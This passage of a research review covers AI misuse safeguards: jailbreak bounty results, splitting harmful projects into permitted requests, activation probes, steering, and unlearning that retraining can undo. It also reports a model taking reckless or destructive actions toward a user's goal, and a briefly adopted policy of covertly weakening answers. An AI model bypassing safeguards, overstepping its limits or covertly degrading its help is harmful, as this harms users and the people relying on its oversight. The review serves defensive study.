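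| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one approach to the final filters | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success |
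| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions |

The thousand hours of the public bounty are weaker evidence than they appear, because participants attacked Opus 4.8, whose probe had the same training data as Fable 5's but was fitted to a different model. Participants also couldn't automate their attacks through a direct connection or go back to an earlier point after a block, as a real attacker might. The AI Security Institute attacked the final version of the filters and got further in far less time. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it needed doesn't measure how robust the filters are.

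Another partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on Fable 5 with single harmful requests, and none worked. Together, these results suggest that techniques copied from the internet will usually fail, but specialists with a few days can make real progress. This is roughly the standard Anthropic set for itself.

The figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may not apply to Fable 5.2, because each new model needs its own probe and misses are more serious when the model is more capable.

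### Grading a bypass

In July, Anthropic also published a draft of the scoring system for bypasses, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a bypass on the four measures that Anthropic outlined in June, and the sum gives a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if no quick repair exists, but they can't lower it. If the bypass gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools, the assessor rates it CJS-0 and stops scoring.

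The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but the same behaviour today has a severity of zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The measure of how easily others could find a bypass is debatable. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, but an intelligence service could do that work and keep the result secret. Assessors could correct for this by raising the level, if they know that such an attacker has the technique.

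On this scale, Anthropic had found no critical bypass of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 as of September. A critical bypass is easy to find, easy to use and effective across most tasks on a highly capable model, so there could still be quite serious bypasses below that level.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that there is no foolproof way to stop people from using AI models for harmful tasks. One reason is that a harmful project can consist of many steps, each of which a harmless user might reasonably ask for, so even a filter that judged every request correctly could fail to stop it. Blocking all such steps would also block a great deal of ordinary work, while allowing them would let someone who hides the purpose collect the pieces and combine them elsewhere.

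In ten sessions with Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs' testers divided an attack into requests that Anthropic's policy permits. The filters blocked requests that stated the real aim. Six sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. All four exploits were for flaws that were already public, and the approaches took a lot of manual work and didn't transfer to other tasks.

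Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. The system card reports no direct test of this, such as giving the weaker model the same four tasks with the same testers and no help from Fable 5.1.

Splitting a project also takes knowledge, because the attacker has to know which pieces are needed and whether each answer is right. In a simple model of attackers without expertise, Sharma and colleagues assumed a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project, if the steps are independent, is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration. The argument that imperfect filters still hold back novices is reasonable, but it has little bearing on experts, who can fill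 in missing steps themselves.

Within one conversation, a system can judge the pieces of an attack together. 10a Labs found that Fable 5's classifiers responded to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of it had appeared. Refusal training also helps. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 declined later requests in a series because of what the earlier ones had produced.

Developers can also look for misuse after the model has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the safety of the conversation so far. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may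 itself miss some kinds of misuse. A 1% false-positive rate would mean flagging about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, but a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone, and each assessment includes a priority score so that human reviewers can start with the most serious cases. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

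An attacker who splits a harmful request across separate conversations is harder to catch, which is one reason Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic. With those records, the company can connect requests from the same account and perhaps from related accounts. It has no record of what the same person asks another company's model or an open-weight model running on their own computer.

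## What does reading the model's internal activity add?

A filter on requests and answers uses only their text. With white-box access, a developer can also use a probe to detect harmful requests from the model's activations, or steer the model's behavior by changing those activations.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe, the simplest kind, converts its weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

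**p(harmful) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for one token, w₁ to wₙ are the probe's own weights, and b is a constant. The logistic function σ gives 0.5 when the total is zero. It approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones.

Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but suppose a model had only three, and the probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, with b = −3. A cooking question produces activations of 0.5, 1 and 2. The total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 3 = −2, which gives a probability of 12%. A question about making a nerve agent produces activations of 2, 1 and 2. The total is 4 − 1 + 1 − 3 = 1, which gives 73%. With a threshold of 50%, the probe flags only the second question.

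Training such a probe on labelled examples is harder when it has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Anthropic, where each label covers a whole exchange but a harmful exchange may begin with harmless chemistry. If half of the exchanges with the same opening later turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards giving that opening a 50% chance of being harmful. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each token in proportion to eᶻ, where z is the probe's total there. A token with a total of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a total of −2, so treating the opening as harmless adds little to the error. They also averaged the totals over 16 tokens to keep a single odd token from triggering a flag.

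### Why a probe is cheap

The model already computes the activations to produce its answer, so a probe adds only one multiplication and one addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many, because it has to process the conversation again.

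A probe also benefits from the size of the model it is attached to. A text classifier might have to be as large as that model to read the text equally well. Running one that large could double the cost of the service, so developers usually choose a smaller classifier. When a probe does well against a smaller classifier, part of the reason may be that a larger model processed the text.

### Probes against text classifiers at Anthropic

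Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers, one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the other on a model about a third of that size. They set all three to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. They then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training data included no attempts by these people.

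The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and slightly more than the one based on Haiku. However, it flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did. Matching the three on everyday conversations doesn't reveal this difference.

A probe alone thus detected no more than a good text classifier, but averaging their scores stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than averaging the scores of the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that two filters each miss 2% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.04% of attacks get past both, but if they always miss the same attacks, 2% still do. The researchers tuned the mix of the two scores on the same attacks they used for the test, which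 makes the result look slightly better than it should, although an equal mix did nearly as well.

They also built four complete systems and paid people to attack them. In the table, a bypass is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Reads activations | Relative compute | Serious bypasses found | Refusals in live traffic |
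|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | No | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each answer with its request | No | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | No | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | Yes | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

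Because the first stage in the last two systems only passes suspicious exchanges on, it can be fairly quick to raise an alarm without annoying many users. The cost per exchange is:

**cost = first stage + share passed on × second stage**

If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small text classifier takes about 0.33 units and passes on about 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055. The ratio is about eight, which matches the measured difference between the two systems. Most of the saving comes from replacing the first text classifier with the probe. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the full system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the text-only system from 2025.

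There is much less evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. At the rate for the text-only cascade in the third row, we would expect about 1.7 serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce one or none roughly half the time. The bypass rate fell more when the text classifier started reading each answer together with its request than when the probe was added, and that change doesn't require a view of the internals. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed some of the test questions during testing.

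The evidence on refusals is also mixed. Anthropic's announcement compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the 2025 system, a drop of 87%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with newer settings, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the new rate is about a third lower than that version's. The text-only cascade refused slightly less than the system with the probe.

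Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the program found one for the text-only cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show whether such experts could find a universal jailbreak for that system too.

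Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can disguise a model's output more easily than its internal representations. The paid attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together, so their results can't confirm this.

### Google's probes on long and unfamiliar inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on inputs quite unlike the probes' training data. The probes were meant to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They read activations from one layer in the middle of the model, for the request but not the answer. The researchers trained most of the probes on short texts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. The test prompts included long ones, most of which were hundreds of thousands of tokens of program code.

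Simple probes failed badly on long prompts. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The developer could use the highest token score instead, but then any one of 900,000 harmless tokens can cause a false alarm. One probe built this way flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. The design the researchers selected for further tests averages over each run of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, and uses the highest of these averages.

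The table compares two of the probes with text classifiers, which were Gemini models prompted to look for cyberattacks. Lower figures are better in every row.

| Error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |
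| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |

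The selected probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks than either Gemini classifier. But it missed more multi-turn attacks, and about twice as many rewritten attacks as Flash. These last results count against the idea that internal representations are generally harder to fool.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors into one score, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.0%, Pro 2.2% and the selected probe 2.6%. The uncertainties are large, so the three are close to tied, and the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The best did about as well as the selected probe.

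This is a looser comparison than Anthropic's. The Gemini classifiers gave only a yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust them to the same false-positive rate as the probes. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of cyberattack requests, while the Gemini models were given only an instruction. A text classifier trained on the same examples might well have done better than either.

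Google's staged system also divides the work differently from Anthropic's. It relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When the probe sent 8% of requests to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone. One setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, although most of the differences between settings fall within the margin of error. The language model never reviews the requests that the probe flags most confidently, so it can't correct a confident false alarm.

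Google has since put probes informed by this work into live versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Every probe and text classifier they tested missed some attacks that used publicly known techniques.

Both studies trained probes to detect something that a careful reader could usually find in the text. Activations may also contain information that never appears in the text. When Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, Anthropic's analysis of its activations indicated that the model represented those actions as transgressive at the time. A probe for this pattern might stop an agent whose written reasoning looked innocent. Anthropic found the pattern while assessing the model, and has so far not shown that such a probe would work as a restriction.

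### Steering a model away from a skill

A probe can only trigger another measure, such as a block or a fallback. Steering weakens the answer directly by adding *a* × **v** to the activations, where **v** is a direction linked to the capability and *a* is a negative number that sets the strength.

A simple way to find **v** is to run the model on many texts that involve the capability and many that don't, then subtract the second group's average activations from the first group's. The developer can switch steering on for one request and off for the next.

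Steering is hard to confine to one skill. If the model represents another skill by a direction **u**, steering changes that skill's signal by a × (**u** · **v**), where **u** · **v** measures how much the two directions overlap. For example, if a is −5 and the overlap between designing AI training systems and writing ordinary networked software is 0.4, the signal for ordinary software falls by 2. Steering leaves a skill's signal unchanged only if its direction is at right angles to **v**, which is unlikely for closely related skills. Later layers can further complicate these effects.

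*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the best-known comparison of steering methods, tested them on two Gemma models with about 2 and 9 billion weights. Prompting, which means telling the model in words what to do, worked better than all the existing methods that act on the internals. Fine-tuning, which means further training for a specific purpose, came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. These networks are trained to break activations down into many features, with only a few active at a time, in the hope that people can interpret each one.

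*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this. On the same benchmark, sparse autoencoders could come close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, if researchers used labelled examples to choose and name the features. This suggests that part of the original problem was picking the wrong features. The main result still stands, since fine-tuning had also come second to prompting in AxBench. The need for labelled examples also takes away some of the appeal of sparse autoencoders, which can find features without them.

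AxBench is only indirect evidence about restrictions. It mainly measures how well a method brings a chosen concept into a model's answers, whereas a restriction has to keep a skill out of them even when the user wants it. A user may be able to persuade a model to ignore a written instruction, but steering applies regardless of what the user writes. Steering could therefore be the better choice against a determined user even if prompting works better on a cooperative one, and Wu and colleagues' ranking doesn't settle whether it is.

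### The hidden limits in Fable 5

Anthropic briefly planned to use steering as a restriction on a public model. In the system card for Fable 5, published with the model on June 9, 2026, Anthropic announced limits on help with developing frontier (the most advanced) language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The limits covered tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights instead of all of them. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, so it doesn't need a view of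 the internals.

Users would not see these limits, unlike those on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. As quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic also expected them to have minimal effects on the model's behaviour beyond the intended one.

The 0.03% figure is an average over everyone, so the share could be much higher for the affected organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests. They may have sent much more, which would lower that share. The estimate also doesn't cover how much worse the affected answers would have been.

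Anthropic's safety reason was that Fable 5 could help other developers build powerful systems with similar risks sooner, possibly without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that a technical limit would also hold back those most willing to break the rules. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* suggests that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China.

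Anthropic gave a separate reason for hiding the limits. People can test a visible safeguard to find its edges, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because an attacker learns from every visible block that a particular wording failed. But a well-equipped rival could still notice weak answers by comparing them with another model's, while an ordinary researcher would have less reason to check.

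The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics included safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work.

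The most serious objection was that users could not know their results were affected. Someone who gets a refusal can complain or go to another model, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may conclude that the idea was bad, or spend days looking for a mistake in their own code. Hidden limits also prevent outsiders from counting false positives, because nobody can report a restriction they don't know about. Users would have had only Anthropic's estimate, and no way to tell whether it was right about them.

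Anthropic changed the policy within about two days and apologised, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Developers who connect their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

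The reversal left the restriction itself in place. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, thought it legitimate for Anthropic to withhold help with frontier models, even if its motives were partly commercial, and considered the secrecy the serious mistake.

The revised system card also reports that early prototypes of the original approach caused repeated reasoning failures in copies of Mythos 5 that were already in use, along with what Anthropic recorded as signs of apparent distress. The company says the version it launched did not increase those signs compared with the unrestricted model. Still, the prototypes show that altering a model while it works can disrupt its reasoning instead of just lowering its skill in one subject.

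## Can a capability be removed from a trained model?

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so every copy of the model includes the change, whereas anyone who downloads a model can run it without steering. If unlearning removed a capability completely, a jailbreak could not recover it, because the model would no longer contain the knowledge.

Most research on unlearning has concerned privacy, where the aim is to remove particular people's data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Barez, Fu and colleagues (*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2025) consider this the most viable use of unlearning, because the developer can identify the data to remove. They expect capabilities to be harder to remove, because a skill such as exploit writing combines many pieces of knowledge, most of them harmless, and no single group of documents contains it.

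### The forget set and the retain set

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set gives examples of the unwanted knowledge, and the retain set gives examples of what the model should keep. Training then adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible:

**L = L_forget + α × L_retain**

L_forget is small when the model does badly on the forget set, and L_retain is small when it still does well on the retain set. The developer chooses α, and a higher value protects more of the model's other abilities but weakens the forgetting.

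Methods differ mainly in how they define L_forget. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, making the model worse at predicting the forget texts. Barez and colleagues report that this also tends to damage unrelated knowledge. Another method trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads a forget text.

### RMU and the WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for unlearning hazardous knowledge, along with a test to measure that knowledge. The test, WMDP (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and random guessing scores 25%. Questions about weapons would help attackers, so the test covers knowledge that leads up to, is closely related to or forms part of hazardous knowledge. The researchers also withheld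 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. Models had similar accuracy on the withheld and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is reasonable evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for more sensitive knowledge.

Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on the activations of one fairly early layer. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, draws a random direction **u** of length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout. When the model reads a hazardous text, training pushes the layer's activations towards c**u**, where c is a number that sets how large they become. When it reads ordinary text, training holds them close to those of the frozen copy:

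**L_forget = average of ‖h_new − cu‖²**

**L_retain = average of ‖h_new − h_old‖²**

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, so each loss is an average squared distance. Training changes only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

Suppose the layer has three activations, c is 10 and **u** is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the target is (6, 8, 0). A word in a virology paper that produces activations of (1, 2, 2) adds 25 + 36 + 4 = 65 to the forget loss. If training moves them to (5, 8, 0), the word adds only 1, and the length of the activation vector grows from 3 to about 9.4. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing activations that large, so the model can't follow hazardous texts as well.

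The table gives their 2024 results as the percentage of questions answered correctly before and after RMU. The general score comes from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and the last two columns show the scores for two of those subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
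| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. One of them, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5% while cutting its general knowledge score to 44.7%. But RMU's general score is an average over many subjects, which obscures large losses in some of them. Two of the three models fell to roughly chance on introductory virology, and all three lost much of their knowledge of computer security, which a bank's security team would want them to keep. This happened partly because the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and programming texts, but RMU worked better without them, since texts so close to the forget set could teach the model the forgotten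 material again. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

The first tests of robustness were encouraging. Probes trained on the activations of the unlearned models answered the questions only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded against the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The researchers tried just one question from each subject, however. The Center for AI Safety's web page introducing the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether".

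Li and colleagues suspected that changing three layers might hide knowledge more than remove it. When they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They considered this outside the scope of their work because a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it deploys the model.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge is?

RMU needs white-box access but almost no transparency, since nobody has to know what any activation represents. Li and colleagues first tried a method called CUT, which used some understanding of the internals to steer activations on hazardous texts towards the way the model represents a novice. Further tests showed that the benefit came from making the activations larger, whatever their direction, so the researchers switched to a random direction, with no measurable loss.

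Examining the model's internals has been more useful for finding out what RMU does. The LessWrong forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compares Zephyr with its unlearned version and reaches that conclusion. Barez and colleagues also cite an analysis attributing much of the effect to noise that the altered layers add when they detect a hazardous context. If that is right, RMU resembles a filter built into the weights, which disrupts the model's processing of hazardous subjects but leaves much of the knowledge in the other layers in place.

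Several methods try to find the unwanted knowledge first and edit only that. Barez and colleagues describe one that scores each neuron (a single unit within a layer) by how much it contributes when the model reveals private information, and switches off the highest-scoring neurons. Another uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to the unwanted subject and alters those. A third identifies the layers in which a model looks up facts and edits only their weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies this approach to RMU. According to the paper, RMU disturbs all features alike, even though harmful and harmless knowledge overlap in the activations, so the new method selects which features to disturb.

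A smaller edit should do less damage elsewhere, provided it is in the right place. Barez and colleagues say the main weakness of such editing is that the relevant representations are hard to locate, and they report no measured gain over untargeted unlearning. The case for these methods is therefore mostly theoretical so far.

Deciding in advance where a model will store the knowledge has produced a measured gain. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 254-million-weight model on the English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. For a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

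They then retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology texts as well as an ordinary model did. This took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, or two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the Wikipedia collection. A copy of the ordinary model that had undergone RMU needed only 50 steps and 13 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the collection's biology text. A model trained without any articles on biology or its neighbouring subjects also needed 350 steps, so retraining after the new method was close to learning the subject again.

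The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6%. One training run yields two versions, since the developer can keep a copy with the reserved part intact for vetted users. But the method can't help with a model already trained in the usual way. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well their model predicted text, because the model was too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The success owes little to transparency, since the researchers knew where the biology was from having put it there.

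### How much comes back after retraining

Later work has confirmed that most unlearning is easy to undo. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger in which retraining recovered more than 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. Deeb and Roger retrained on one part of the material the model was meant to forget and tested on another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test answers.

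*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey from July 2026, reports an even quicker reversal, in which further training on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. People can therefore undo unlearning by accident, for example when a company adapts a downloaded model to harmless work. The study behind this result concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, which mostly teaches a model to refuse.

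Poor testing has made some methods look stronger than they are. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested whether retraining would restore knowledge about biochemical weapons to models that had undergone several well-known unlearning methods, including some claimed to be robust. None of the methods prevented this once the retraining covered a wide enough range of settings. An attacker who has downloaded a model can keep trying new settings, so a defence that withstands the first few may still fail.

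It is still partly unclear why the knowledge returns so easily. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* links the weakness to which components of the model's representations the unlearning changes, and argues that the minor components matter. If so, studying the internals could improve the method as well as explain its failures.

### Training against tampering

One response is to rehearse the attack while training the defence. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call their version TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. A simulated attacker then retrains a copy of the model for 64 steps, and the developer measures how much of the capability has returned. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats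 the cycle 750 times. With θ for the weights, the loss is:

**L = λ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)**

L_TR measures the attacker's success after retraining, and λ sets how much weight resistance gets compared with keeping the model useful.

The choice of L_TR was crucial. When the researchers tried to maximise the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error spike in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and the effect eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

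Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with up to 26 retraining attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP scores, with the "after" columns averaged over all attacks.

| Subject | No defence | RMU, before | RMU, after | TAR, before | TAR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
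| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The share of the lost score that an attack recovers is:

**(after − before) / (no defence − before)**

For biology, this is 86% with RMU, calculated as (64.9 − 31.2) / (70.5 − 31.2), and 17% with TAR. For cybersecurity, it is 75% with RMU and 22% with TAR.

TAR was a real advance, but it lowered scores on the rest of MMLU by an average of 10.6 points, including a drop from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biology experiment. Averages across attacks also overstate the protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. TAR was less reliable against some kinds of retraining that differed from those in its rehearsals. The researchers showed that they could patch individual gaps and expected that others could easily fix them, but an open-weight developer has to find every gap before release. TAR was also much weaker at protecting refusals.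 After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its experiments because of the method's cost and "delicate nature". It cites two studies which found that TAR resisted retraining poorly and made models noticeably less fluent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that a cheaper method has matched TAR's robustness. This method looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the model's behaviour, so an attacker has to change them more to restore the removed capability.

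### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

All these defences leave the old weights largely in place. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a problem. The team trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean nearly perfectly. But when both models were retrained on Korean, it learned the language much faster than the oracle did.

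A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The starting weights therefore made the difference, which nobody could have discovered by comparing the models' answers.

Lee and colleagues use this kind of imitation, known as distillation, as a defence. The developer applies ordinary unlearning to a model and then distils the result into a fresh one. The fresh model learns to do what the unlearned model still does, but it cannot copy knowledge that never appears in the unlearned model's outputs. In tests on Korean, and on multiplication and division, the distilled models resisted retraining far better than models with unlearning alone, and some resisted it almost as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

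The result of distillation depends on the quality of the unlearning step before it. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for a method that makes outputs uninformative. Distilling the RMU model gave a weaker defence.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the weights of the unlearned model, θ, with random noise, N:

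**θ_damaged = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N**

With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, only noise is left, so the developer is in effect training a fresh model. Values in between destroy part of what the weights contain, and distillation then restores the wanted abilities. More damage made the model more robust but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also resisted long retraining better than several other robust methods, including one that optimizes for weights insensitive to small changes.

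On WMDP, the advantage was much smaller. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and a fairly mild setting that shrank every weight by a quarter. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That may be right, and a large developer could do more. But the strongest results also come from the easiest cases, since Korean is much easier to separate from English than exploit writing is from programming.

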